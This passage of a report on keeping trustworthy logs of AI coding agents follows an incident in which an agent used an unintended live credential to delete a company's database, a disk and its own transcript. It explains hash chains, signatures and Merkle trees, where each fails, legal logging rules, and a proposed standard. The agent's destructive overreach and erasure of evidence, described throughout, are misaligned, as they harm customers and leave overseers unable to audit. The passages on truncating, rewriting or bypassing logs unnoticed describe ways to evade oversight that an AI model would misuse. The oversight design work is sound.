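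The privacy objection was strong because the order preserved a vast number of people's private conversations for more than four months in case a small fraction of those conversations mattered. The later reliance on a sample suggests a narrower hold might have been enough, but a sample taken only from conversations users had kept would have missed the ones the publishers most suspected.

A hold after an agent accident can be far smaller. Fernhill is asking only for its own records of one session from one evening. Those records may still contain passwords and customers' details, so the company should change the passwords, restrict who can open the copy and delete it when the dispute is over. If Fernhill has customers in Europe, it also needs a reason under data protection law to keep their details that long, and a legal claim can be one.

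## How can a log be built that the agent cannot erase unnoticed?

A litigation hold would have come too late to save Fernhill's own transcript. Fernhill needed a log that was out of the agent's reach before the session began. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have worked on the similar problem of keeping computer logs that an intruder cannot rewrite unnoticed. Their methods work and need little computing power, but they protect less than people tend to assume.

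### Four properties

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examines six claims that companies commonly make about their agents. One of them is "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." This mixes up several properties, and a log can have any of them without the others:

- The log resists deletion if the agent cannot destroy it. Fernhill's transcript failed here.
- It reveals alteration if a reader can tell that someone has changed, removed or reordered entries since the recorder wrote them.
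- It is complete if it contains everything the agent did that the log is supposed to cover.
- It was true when written if each entry describes what really happened.

Engineers call a log with the second property tamper-evident. "Tamper-proof" would mean that nobody can alter the log, and according to Zhao, no evidence could show that. Most of the cryptography concerns only the second property, and a tamper-evident log can still be incomplete. The SWE-agent records that lacked some of the model's tool calls, for example, could have been tamper-evident.

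### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash chain stores a hash beside each log entry and feeds it into the next one:

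h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry i)

The sign || joins the two pieces end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The fifth hash therefore depends on all five entries and their order.

Suppose that Fernhill's harness had kept such a chain on 3 March, and that someone later removed the third entry and its hash. A reader checks the remaining entries by calculating each hash again:

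| Entry | What it records | Stored hash comes from | Reader calculates from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer's instruction | h(0) and entry 1 | h(0) and entry 1 | Match |
| 2 | The agent finds a credential | h(1) and entry 2 | h(1) and entry 2 | Match |
| 3 | The agent asks to delete the live database | h(2) and entry 3 | (removed) | (removed) |
| 4 | The agent lists the storage disks | h(3) and entry 4 | h(2) and entry 4 | Mismatch |
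| 5 | The agent asks to delete a disk | h(4) and entry 5 | h(4) and entry 5 | Match |

The mismatch tells the reader that something is wrong between the second and fourth entries, but not what the missing entry said.

A chain on its own has two serious gaps. If someone cuts off the last three entries, the first two still form a valid chain, and a reader would conclude that the agent found a credential and did nothing with it. Someone could also remove the third entry and recalculate every hash after it. The hash function is public and uses no secret, so anyone who can edit the file can do this, and the altered chain will pass every check.

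Both changes can be detected if somebody else has a copy of h(5). The shortened log ends in h(2) and the rewritten one ends in a new value, so neither matches the copy. The copy is only 32 bytes long and reveals almost nothing about the log.

Tests of recent designs show the same gap at the end of the log. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a signed log that exposed changes to an entry's timestamp, tool or model but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Their chain caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the last entry, because no later hash depended on it.

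The outside copy has to be recent, because it protects only the entries that existed when someone made it. Fernhill's agent needed only minutes, so an hourly copy would probably have missed the whole session. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, suggest that machines enter one another's latest hashes in their own logs. Anyone rewriting one log would then have to rewrite the others too. They also point out that a person could read a shortened hash of about 20 digits over the telephone.

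### Keys that the agent does not hold

Digital signatures make it much harder to recalculate a chain unnoticed. The recorder signs each hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who rewrites the chain needs new signatures, which require the private key. This works only if the agent cannot read that key. If the recorder runs under the same user account as the agent and keeps its key in the home directory, the agent could use the key to sign a false log.

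Nian and colleagues rate a log's integrity as 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained, and 3 for signed. The scale is useful, but even a signed log has two weaknesses. If someone deletes the last three entries of a five-entry log, the signatures on the first two stay valid, so they don't reveal the deletion. Anyone who has the private key can also rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

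Fernhill would sign the log with its own key, which does not help Ruiz much because she has to consider that the company, as well as the agent, might alter the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that any log an operator keeps within its own systems may be tamper-evident, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. Zhao would therefore check the log's signatures and chain against a checkpoint, such as a recent hash, that another party holds. For a dispute like Ruiz's, the outside checkpoint is probably more useful than the signatures.

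#### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder who takes over a machine may find its key there. Cryptographers developed forward security to protect the log entries written before such a break-in. Bellare and Yee (2001; first version 1998) applied the idea to access logs. Schneier and Kelsey published a similar scheme that also uses a hash chain.

In the Schneier and Kelsey scheme, the recorder and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key, A(0). The recorder uses its current key to calculate a check value for each entry, which nobody can produce without that key. It then hashes the key to get the next one, so that A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and permanently erases the old key. An intruder who arrives after the hundredth entry finds only A(101) and cannot reverse the hash to recover A(100), so they cannot forge the hundredth entry. The trusted machine can calculate every key from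 A(0) and check the whole log.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an attacker controls U, the machine keeping the log, "U will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write". This limit matters more with an agent, which is on the machine from the first entry, than with an intruder who breaks in later. If the agent can read the recorder's memory or files, it could have the first key, and forward security would protect none of the entries. The recorder should therefore run under a different account or on a different machine. The changing keys are then a second line of defence in case the agent gets across that boundary.

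Ma and Tsudik pointed out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that both schemes also fail to detect entries removed from the end of a log that is still open, unless the trusted machine already knows how many entries there should be. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a properly closed log ends with a final entry that someone who cuts the log short cannot forge. But a crash also leaves a log without that entry, so its absence is only weak evidence of tampering.

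Ma and Tsudik's scheme combines all the signatures into one. The recorder adds each new signature to a running total that covers the whole log, then erases the separate signature. Someone who deletes the last three of five entries still has a total for five and cannot reduce it to a total for two. This makes the deletion detectable if the log survives, but at Fernhill the running total would have been on the same disk as everything else.

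### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inefficient for checking one entry in a very long log, because the reader has to process everything between that entry and the last trusted hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the example of a log with 80 million events, where proving that one event belongs to the log could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain. Their prototype, which used a version of a Merkle tree, did it with 3 kilobytes.

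To build a Merkle tree, the recorder hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash is left, called the root. Take a log of eight entries. To prove that the third belongs to it, Fernhill would hand over the entry itself and three hashes:

1. the hash of entry 4
2. the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
3. the combined hash of entries 5 to 8

The reader hashes entry 3, then joins the result with each of the three hashes in order, hashing after each join. If the final value matches a root obtained from a separate source, the entry is genuine.

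Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A million is slightly less than 2^20, so the proof for a log of a million entries contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A short proof also protects privacy. Fernhill could give Ruiz the entry with the engineer's instruction and prove it was genuine without revealing other customers' details. Her lawyer would still want to see the entries around it, because the proof doesn't show what they contain.

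The tree can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's, with no old entries removed or changed. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains the same approach for a public log whose publisher might benefit from adding an entry today and removing it tomorrow.

Someone still has to ask for these proofs. Crosby and Wallach stress that an unaudited log is not tamper-evident, because a dishonest log-keeper can safely change any event they know will go unchecked. The auditors also have to compare roots with one another, or the log-keeper could show them different histories that are each consistent. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, neither the chain nor the tree exposed a second history of this kind, but publishing the roots externally exposed it in all ten trials.

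For a single session with a few hundred tool calls, a chain with an outside copy of the latest hash would be enough for Fernhill. A tree makes more sense for a tool maker or hosting company that keeps millions of entries for many customers.

### Storage that the agent cannot delete

None of this would have preserved Fernhill's transcript. Schneier and Kelsey write that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires a medium nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

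Many write-once products are ordinary disks with software that prevents files from being overwritten or deleted. Someone with full access to the storage company's machines could bypass the software, but Fernhill's agent had only Fernhill's credentials. Fernhill would mainly need to check whether any of its own credentials can lift the restriction, and keep those away from the agent.

The simplest protection is to send every entry to a separate account as soon as the recorder writes it. Schneier and Kelsey say the problem they address disappears if the logging machine always has a fast and reliable connection to a trusted one. They had in mind devices such as electronic wallets, which contact a bank only now and then. A coding agent usually can't take a step without contacting the developer's servers, so it nearly always has such a connection.

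The agent's machine should have a credential that can add entries to the second account but not change or delete them. The account should not depend on anything the agent can delete, unlike PocketOS's backups, which depended on the volume that held the database. The recorder should send each entry before it runs the command. If it waits for the command to finish, the entry about deleting the disk may be lost with the disk.

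Fernhill would also have to decide what happens when the second account is unavailable. In Agent Flight Recorder, the agent keeps working when the outside service is down, and the unprotected part of the log grows until the connection returns. That seems reasonable when the agent is only reading files, but it would be safer to make it wait before deleting a disk.

### What signed logs cost

Several recent designs combine these mechanisms, and their published timings are easy to misread because they cover very different amounts of work:

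| Source | Work timed | Typical time | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | A full check before each tool call, including a network round trip | 8.3 milliseconds | 1,000 calls in a row |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All identity and policy checks for a request with one tool call | 0.174 milliseconds | 5,000 runs on one laptop |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording one event with a chain, a tree and outside anchoring | 0.048 milliseconds | 10,000 artificial events, 30 runs, one machine |

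Nian and colleagues' figure of 8.3 milliseconds is the median time that a program called Aegis takes to intercept a tool call, scan it for signs of danger, apply the deployer's rules and write a signed, hash-chained record. The slowest 1% of calls took at least 23.1 milliseconds. Signing is probably a tiny part of the total. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) measured a common type of signature on an Apple processor and found that signing took 0.023 milliseconds and checking took 0.067. A model call takes between 1 and 30 seconds, according to Nian and colleagues, so even the full 8.3 milliseconds adds very little delay by comparison.

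The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues added about 28 microseconds per event to the 20 that plain logging took in the same test. They report the added time as 48 microseconds, which is the total. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for plain logging. Every hundredth event took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder then built a tree and prepared to publish its root.

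The design publishes the roots on a blockchain, a public record shared by many computers, so that no single company can rewrite it. At the assumed fees, publishing one root per 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Fernhill's agent may have finished in fewer than 100 events, in which case the system would have published no root before the disk was gone. Publishing a root every ten events would still cost only about $23 per 100,000 events on the cheaper network.

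Fernhill probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper when the parties agree on one beforehand. They think a blockchain is worthwhile when two organisations have not agreed on whom to trust. Ruiz and Fernhill never discussed logs, but a court might well accept a timestamp from an independent service that Fernhill chose before the dispute.

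The evidence for Agent Flight Recorder is still limited. The main tests used artificial events, and the only real events were 38 from five coding sessions. The tests also included no comparison with other systems that protect logs.

#### Entries lost by accident

A log stored out of the agent's reach can still lose records when nobody attacks it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system that splits the planning, approval, execution and auditing of an agent's actions among separate components. These components write to a shared ledger outside the area that the agent can change. The ledger was complete when the test cases ran one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of the records when two processes wrote to it at once, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight.

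Jing fixed this by making the processes take turns and forcing each record onto the disk before the next write began. After that, no records went missing in five repetitions with up to eight processes, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the ledger had also been skipping damaged lines without warning, so Jing added a separate check to count them.

Jing ran all of this on one Windows computer with custom software, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the cause is common enough that a tool running several helper agents at once could easily have the same fault. A hash chain might not reveal the fault, because an entry that disappears before joining the chain leaves no gap. Agent Flight Recorder avoids the problem by sending all entries through a single writer.

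Old records can also become slow to find. Jing's system took 676 milliseconds to look up the oldest record in a ledger of 50,000 lines, and still took 228 milliseconds after improvements. A timing from an empty log is a poor guide to how the system will perform after a year of use.

### What cryptography cannot do

A surviving hash cannot restore an erased log if nobody has a copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a published root would then prove only that a log had existed. The root could still authenticate a backup found later, but only if the backup matched the original exactly.

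In principle, a surviving hash could also test someone's memory. If the first hash in Fernhill's chain had survived, an expert could hash the words the engineer says he wrote and check whether the result matched. The expert would also need the rest of the entry, including the exact time, and the attempt would be hopeless if the entry contained even one random identifier.

A log also cannot show an action that never reached the recorder. In one possible version of the evening at Fernhill, the agent sends two deletion requests and the recorder logs both. In another, the agent also sends a third request that bypasses the recorder. The two logs have the same entries, hashes and signatures, so no test of the log alone could show which version happened. Zhao proves a general form of this result under stated assumptions, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder is not meant to provide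 a complete record. They suggest that special hardware could one day confirm that the recording software was running unmodified, which would make a bypass harder but not impossible.

To check for missing actions, an auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write. Zhao gives the example of a mail server that every outgoing email passes through. The auditor compares the server's log with the agent's and looks for emails that appear in only one of them. The infrastructure provider's log could serve the same purpose for Fernhill. If the provider recorded two deletion requests and Fernhill's log contained only one, Fernhill's log would be missing an entry.

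*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes making such second records routine. The service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. Under this scheme, Fernhill's infrastructure provider would have issued receipts for both deletions, and the agent could not have erased them by deleting Fernhill's disk. But the receipts would not include the engineer's instruction, and Ruiz could not read them unless Fernhill decrypted them. The scheme also depends on hosting companies and other services agreeing to issue receipts.

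Finally, a hash chain protects a false entry just as well as a true one. Dai and colleagues added a chain to aider, a coding tool, and then made the tool write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. A hash chain would not have exposed the false entries in OpenAI's transcripts either, because they were already false when they were recorded.

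A second record helps here too. Dai and colleagues checked records against a log they kept outside the harness. Using rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. On another set, in five record formats, they caught 109 of 115 altered records. These were single alterations that the researchers had made themselves, and a test environment protected the second log. A deployer would have to keep its own second log somewhere the agent could not reach. Fernhill had part of a second log for a while, in the developer's copy of the session.

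## What should an agent deployment be required to record?

Fernhill could have kept its transcript out of the agent's reach at very little cost, but probably no law required it to. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to log what AI systems do, but its logging rules do not apply to anyone yet.

### The AI Act's logging rules

Three articles cover logs, all for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Both duties cover only logs under the company's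 control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

The rules were due to apply from August 2026 to systems used in sensitive fields such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 but left the three articles unchanged. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

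None of the three articles mentions tamper evidence. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. For other systems, the Act does not specify which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute points out. A plain text file that the agent can edit might therefore satisfy Article 12.

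A deployer whose agent wiped that file within minutes would struggle to show that it had kept its logs for six months. The retention duty therefore gives companies some reason to guard against deletion, but much less to guard against false entries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, see regulators converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. That overstates the AI Act, whose logging articles explicitly require only automatic recording. The Commission could go further in the guidelines it must issue on Articles 12 and 26.

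The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order companies to retain data it needs to check compliance. Like a litigation hold, such an order can preserve only data that still exists. This power mainly applies to companies that build an agent on their own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their coding tools. National authorities supervise deployers such as Fernhill.

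### Is a coding agent high-risk?

An ordinary coding agent is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify either by being a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, or by serving one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act. The annex does not list software development.

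The nearest entry covers critical digital infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls it a "narrow gateway" because the provider must intend the AI to be a safety component. The European Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An agent with the wrong credential can destroy as much data as a fire in that centre, but providers don't sell such an agent as a safety component.

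A tool maker could still bring its product under the rules through careless marketing. Under the draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests they are possible. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads this as covering agentic platforms. William Fry, another firm, says the Commission would treat agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so the rules would also cover a small helper agent inside a recruitment tool.

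Fernhill's duty to keep logs could then depend on how the tool maker wrote its sales material, even though the agent did the same work on the same database either way. Fernhill could also trigger the duty by using its coding agent to rank job applicants, and it would then take on a provider's obligations as well. But the guidelines are a draft and not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

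### Stockbrokers and federal agencies

American stockbrokers have much stricter rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep most business records for three or six years, depending on the type. Until 2023, a broker that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Brokers can now use a system with a time-stamped audit trail instead. The system must record every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also make it possible to recreate the original record.

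That alternative would protect Fernhill only if the audit trail were beyond the agent's reach. Two other parts of the rule would be useful for agents without changes. The broker must have a backup system or equivalent redundancy, and it must name a senior executive or an outside company that commits to giving regulators the records if the broker does not.

Special Publication 800-53, from the American standards institute NIST, is a more flexible catalogue of security controls. Federal agencies must use it, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. Its audit controls require records of what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and which people or programs were involved. Organisations must protect these records from unauthorised access, change and deletion, but they choose how long to keep them.

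This fits agents less well than it appears to. Fernhill's agent worked under the engineer's account, so a log that met NIST's list might name only the engineer and omit both his instruction and the summary the model was working from. The agent's deletion of the transcript was arguably authorised, since the account had permission to delete the disk. NIST's control for storing audit records on a physically separate system would have saved the transcript, but NIST includes it by default only for systems where a failure would have severe effects.

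### The flight recorder

Engineers design an airliner's flight recorders to survive the crash they record. One recorder stores readings such as speed, altitude and control positions, and another stores cockpit sound. Each recorder's memory is in an armoured case that must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. The designers start from the worst that can happen to the aircraft and work back to what the recorder needs.

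A recorder can survive an accident and still lose the evidence. On 5 January 2024, minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of the Boeing 737. The aircraft landed safely with its recorders undamaged, but the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody cut its power in time. By the time a maintenance team went to get it, it had recorded over the whole emergency.

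Congress responded in May 2024 by requiring voice recorders that keep 25 hours of audio, and gave airlines six years to refit existing aircraft. European rules had required 25 hours on new large airliners since 2021.

Investigators of the same accident lacked other records too. Four bolts that should have held the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel in September 2023, but Boeing had no document recording the work. The factory's security cameras might have shown who did it, but Boeing kept the footage for only 30 days. Fernhill's developer kept its copy of the session for the same period, and in both cases the period ended before the people who needed the record knew that anything had gone wrong.

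Flight recorders are an imperfect model for agent records in several ways. People usually know at once when an aircraft has crashed, but Ruiz found out about her booking after 39 days, so a recording that kept only the latest 25 hours would have been useless to her. A flight recorder takes its readings from sensors, while a harness records only what passes through it. Public investigators also have the legal power to collect an airliner's recorders, but none would have come to Fernhill.

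A flight recorder's armoured case protects the recording from heat and impact, but it doesn't prevent someone in the cockpit from stopping the recorder. After SilkAir flight 185 crashed in Indonesia in 1997, American investigators suspected that someone had deliberately cut the power to the voice recorder. Indonesia's investigators thought the evidence was inconclusive. An agent with access to its own log is like a pilot who can reach the recorder's circuit breaker. Agents have an advantage over aircraft because a harness can send each log entry elsewhere as it writes it, so it doesn't need an armoured box.

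### What a usable record contains

A log can survive and still not answer the question that people bring to it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues set out five conditions, which they call dimensions, for reaching a sound verdict on what an agent did:

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | How a surviving log could fail at Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It records a deletion but not which database |
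| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out a refused request and a retry |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names a helper agent but not who started it |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Someone could have edited it unnoticed |

Each condition can fail while the other four hold. Integrity matters most, because a record nobody can trust is of little use even if it answers the other questions well. Nian and colleagues found that the existing tools and frameworks they surveyed most often neglected integrity and lifecycle coverage, and that none met all five conditions.

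They also prove a small result about policy checkability, which applies to rules that a machine could check, such as "no agent may delete live data unless a person approved it first". If a field needed to check the rule is missing from every logged step that could help decide it, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule. Fernhill could have 10,000 entries with every command and result, but if none of them records approvals, nobody can use them to decide whether a live deletion broke this rule.

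Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", and it is nearly true by definition. It also has exceptions in practice, since a log that shows no live deletions at all would show whether the rule was followed without an approval field. But it does suggest that a deployer should write down the rules it wants to be able to check before it decides what to log, whereas most harnesses log whatever is convenient.

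Lifecycle coverage is hard to verify because a missing approval in the log can mean either that nobody gave one or that the harness did not record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that the log may need explicit markers where each phase starts and ends, and they treat this as an open problem.

### Who should build the log and who should configure it

The Singapore Consensus divides responsibility for logging between agent developers and deployers. Developers (in Fernhill's case, mainly the tool maker) should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers should adapt the logging to their circumstances, protect the log, make it tamper-evident and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

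This is a sensible division, but it leaves the deployer to protect a log whose location the tool maker chose. Fernhill's engineer may never have thought about where the harness kept its transcript. Bengio and colleagues give the main responsibility for isolating agents from the rest of a computer to whoever controls the product. Applying the same principle to the log's default location would work better than leaving it to the deployer.

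Their guidance on auditability also assigns no tasks to cloud platforms or model developers. But at Fernhill, the infrastructure provider had the only surviving record of the two deletions, and only the model developer could decrypt the agent's reasoning. A logging standard should assign duties to both.

### A proposal: the survival test

No legislature or standards body has adopted the following standard, which is a proposal based on these rules and their failures. Its central requirement is that the record would survive the worst action that the agent's permissions allow. To test this, a deployer would:

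1. list every credential the agent could reach, including any that nobody meant to give it
2. work out the most destructive use of each one, such as deleting backups, shortening a retention period or switching off the recorder
3. assume that the agent does all of this in one session, as fast as the systems allow
4. check what record would remain, and who could read it

PocketOS kept its evidence because the agent happened to delete something on another company's servers. If the agent could also delete files on the user's machine, as coding agents usually can, PocketOS would have failed the test even though it lost no important evidence. The test depends on what the agent could have done, because a deployer cannot know in advance which mistake the agent will make.

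The first step is the hardest because a company cannot list what it has overlooked. Fernhill and PocketOS each had a credential that could do more than they realized. A company should therefore keep the log in a separate account, where no credential it uses in its daily work can delete it. An agent might still use an overlooked credential to destroy the database, but the record of how that happened would survive.

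#### What to record

The harness would write these entries, and would send each action entry to the separate account before running the command:

| Entry | Required fields | What it would show at Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| Session start | Who started it, the exact instruction, standing instructions, model version and settings, tools and permissions | Whether the engineer wrote "test system only" |
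| Action | Sequence number, time, full command, target, whether the target is live, credential used, and which agent or person delegated the work | Which credential reached the live database |
| Result | Time, output or error | Whether a "disk full" warning came before the second deletion |
| Approval | Whether the agent asked, what the person saw, who answered and how | Whether anyone agreed to the deletion |
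| Change of context | The old text and the summary that replaced it | Whether the restriction was still in front of the model |
| Session end | Reason for ending and total number of entries | Whether the log is complete to the end |

The log would mark the start and end of each approval, retry, summary and task given to a helper agent. A start marker without an end marker would show that something interrupted the activity or the recording. If an action needed no approval, the log would record that, so an empty field would always mean a fault. Sequence numbers would help reveal an activity that had lost both markers.

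The deployer would also store the encrypted reasoning, and the developer would keep the means to decrypt it for as long as the deployer had to keep the log. Hash chains with an outside copy of the latest hash would make later changes detectable.

#### How much protection, and for how long

The requirements would depend on the harm the agent could do, whatever task it had been given:

| Worst harm within the agent's reach | Record required | Kept for |
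|---|---|---|
| Damage to copies that the deployer can easily replace | The harness's ordinary transcript | 30 days |
| Permanent loss of the deployer's own data | All the entries above, in a separate account | 6 months |
| Loss of data, money or services that outsiders rely on | The same, plus an outside copy of the latest hash and a second record from the infrastructure provider; no destructive action while the log is unavailable | 18 months |
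| Danger to life or essential services | The same, with a full copy held by an independent body | A period set by the regulator for that field |

The six months match the AI Act's minimum. The 18 months are a judgment based on how long customers may take to discover a loss. If tour groups book hotels up to a year ahead, some of Fernhill's customers would not discover a loss for a year and would then need time to complain. A business whose customers discover losses faster could justify a shorter period.

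The engineer had only asked Fernhill's agent to tidy a test system, which is a lowest-tier task, but the systems it could reach put it in the third tier. Fernhill did not know about the live credential and would have classified the agent wrongly. The standard would therefore put an agent in the third tier unless the deployer had isolated it from live systems and checked that the isolation worked.

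*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, instead sorts deployments into three tiers, based on whether one organisation governs all the agents, several share a set of rules, or nobody is in charge. The tiers help decide who can act when agents from different companies deal with one another, but they would be a poor guide to logging, because a single agent inside one company can do as much damage as Fernhill's did.

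#### Who can see it

In the third and fourth tiers, the deployer would name someone outside the company who could produce the log if the company refused, much as Rule 17a-4 requires of stockbrokers. A customer with evidence of a loss could ask this person to preserve the log of the relevant session immediately. She would not automatically get to read it, but an independent examiner could check it and report on the entries that concerned her. A court could order further disclosure.

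### Fernhill under the proposed standard

Suppose Fernhill's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each one needs 20 KB for the command, its result and the other fields. That is 200 MB a day, or about 110 GB over eighteen months. At 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, a fairly typical price for cloud storage, Fernhill would pay less than $3 a month to store eighteen months of logs.

The estimate assumes the harness stores only what is new at each step. If it saved the model's whole context every time, an entry with 100,000 tokens of text might need 400 KB. Eighteen months would then take about 2.2 TB and cost around $55 a month. Storing only the changes is cheaper and still lets an investigator rebuild the context, provided the harness saves the text from before and after each summarization.

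On 11 April, Ruiz's lawyer could ask for a record that was 39 days old and due to be kept for more than 16 more months. The start entry would show whether the instruction was careless. The change-of-context entries would show whether the harness had dropped a clear restriction. If the restriction was still in the context when the agent deleted the database, the model had acted against it. The court could then choose between the three explanations that seemed equally likely without the transcript. It might still not know whether the agent deleted the disk to hide something, and it could miss any action that bypassed the harness unless the infrastructure provider had recorded it.

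### Cost, privacy, trade secrets and small deployers

Storage is cheap, but people's time is expensive. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, the program that checks tool calls before they run, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, someone reviewing every flagged call at Fernhill would face about 120 false alarms a day. The proposal therefore requires a record of every action, but does not require anyone to read every record or approve every action. The third tier could also delay work, because agents would have to stop before a destructive action whenever the log was unavailable. A company that runs clean-up jobs overnight could be delayed by a morning.

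Privacy is a stronger objection, because a log that nobody can delete for 18 months may contain passwords, customers' details and a detailed record of how each engineer works. Bengio and colleagues note Google's warning that logs themselves become targets for attackers. Shorter retention would reduce this risk, and the AI Act lets data protection law override its six-month retention requirement.

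The harness can remove much of the danger by recording the name of a credential instead of the password, and by encrypting each customer's details under a separate key. Fernhill could then erase one customer's details by destroying her key, leaving the rest of the log intact. But if the harness redacts a field that a rule depends on, nobody can check that rule, so deployers should consult their list of rules when deciding which fields to hide. Some intrusion on privacy remains, which is hard to justify for an agent that can only damage replaceable copies, so the lowest tier keeps the usual 30-day retention period.

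Tool makers may object that the log would reveal their standing instructions, and developers may object that it would reveal their models' reasoning. But a duty to keep these records does not require showing them to competitors. The deployer can store them encrypted, and the independent examiner can read them under a duty of confidence. A developer would still have some reason to worry that a rival might cause an incident to get the developer's model's reasoning examined, but the examiner's report need not quote any of that reasoning.

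Small deployers cannot be expected to design any of this. A freelance web designer may have no second account and nobody to run one. The EU's amendments let small companies use a simpler form for their technical documentation but do not exempt them from the logging articles. It would help them more to require tool makers to ship a harness that passes the test by default, with a protected log that stays on unless the user turns it off.

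That default is harder to choose for the woman whose agent erased her family photographs. Her transcript would be safest on the tool maker's servers, but she may not want a company to hold a record of everything on her laptop. The harness could instead keep it on her own machine, under an account that the agent cannot use. That copy would survive if the agent wiped her home directory by mistake, but an agent with administrator rights could still delete it. She should be able to choose where the transcript is stored when she installs the tool.

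## Who should have to prove what happened?

If Fernhill had kept a protected log, the court could read it. But many companies will not keep one, and even a good log can disappear. Courts still have to decide those cases, and the result may depend on who has the burden of proof.

A rule about that burden should work in at least three disputes. In the simplest, Ruiz sues Fernhill for her $9,000. Fernhill might also sue the tool maker for the cost of losing its database. Or Ruiz might sue the developer, whose copy of the session expired on schedule on 2 April, before she knew she had a claim. That copy would have shown whether the engineer wrote "test system only" and whether those words were still in the model's context when it deleted the database.

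### Leaving the burden on the customer

The ordinary rule that victims must prove what caused their harm protects companies from paying for things they didn't do. Suppose 300 customers are in Ruiz's position, all with the transcript gone. The deployer's careless instruction caused the deletion in 100 cases, the harness dropped a clear restriction in another 100, and the model failed to follow one in the rest. If the customers must prove their case against the deployers, all 300 lose, wrongly in 100 cases. If the deployers must prove that they were not at fault, and none of them can, they pay in all 300 cases, wrongly in 200. Even the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which proposed logging by design in 2019 and favoured several presumptions for victims, kept this as the general rule.

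The ordinary rule looks much worse once the other companies are included, because all 300 customers would also lose against the tool maker and the developer.

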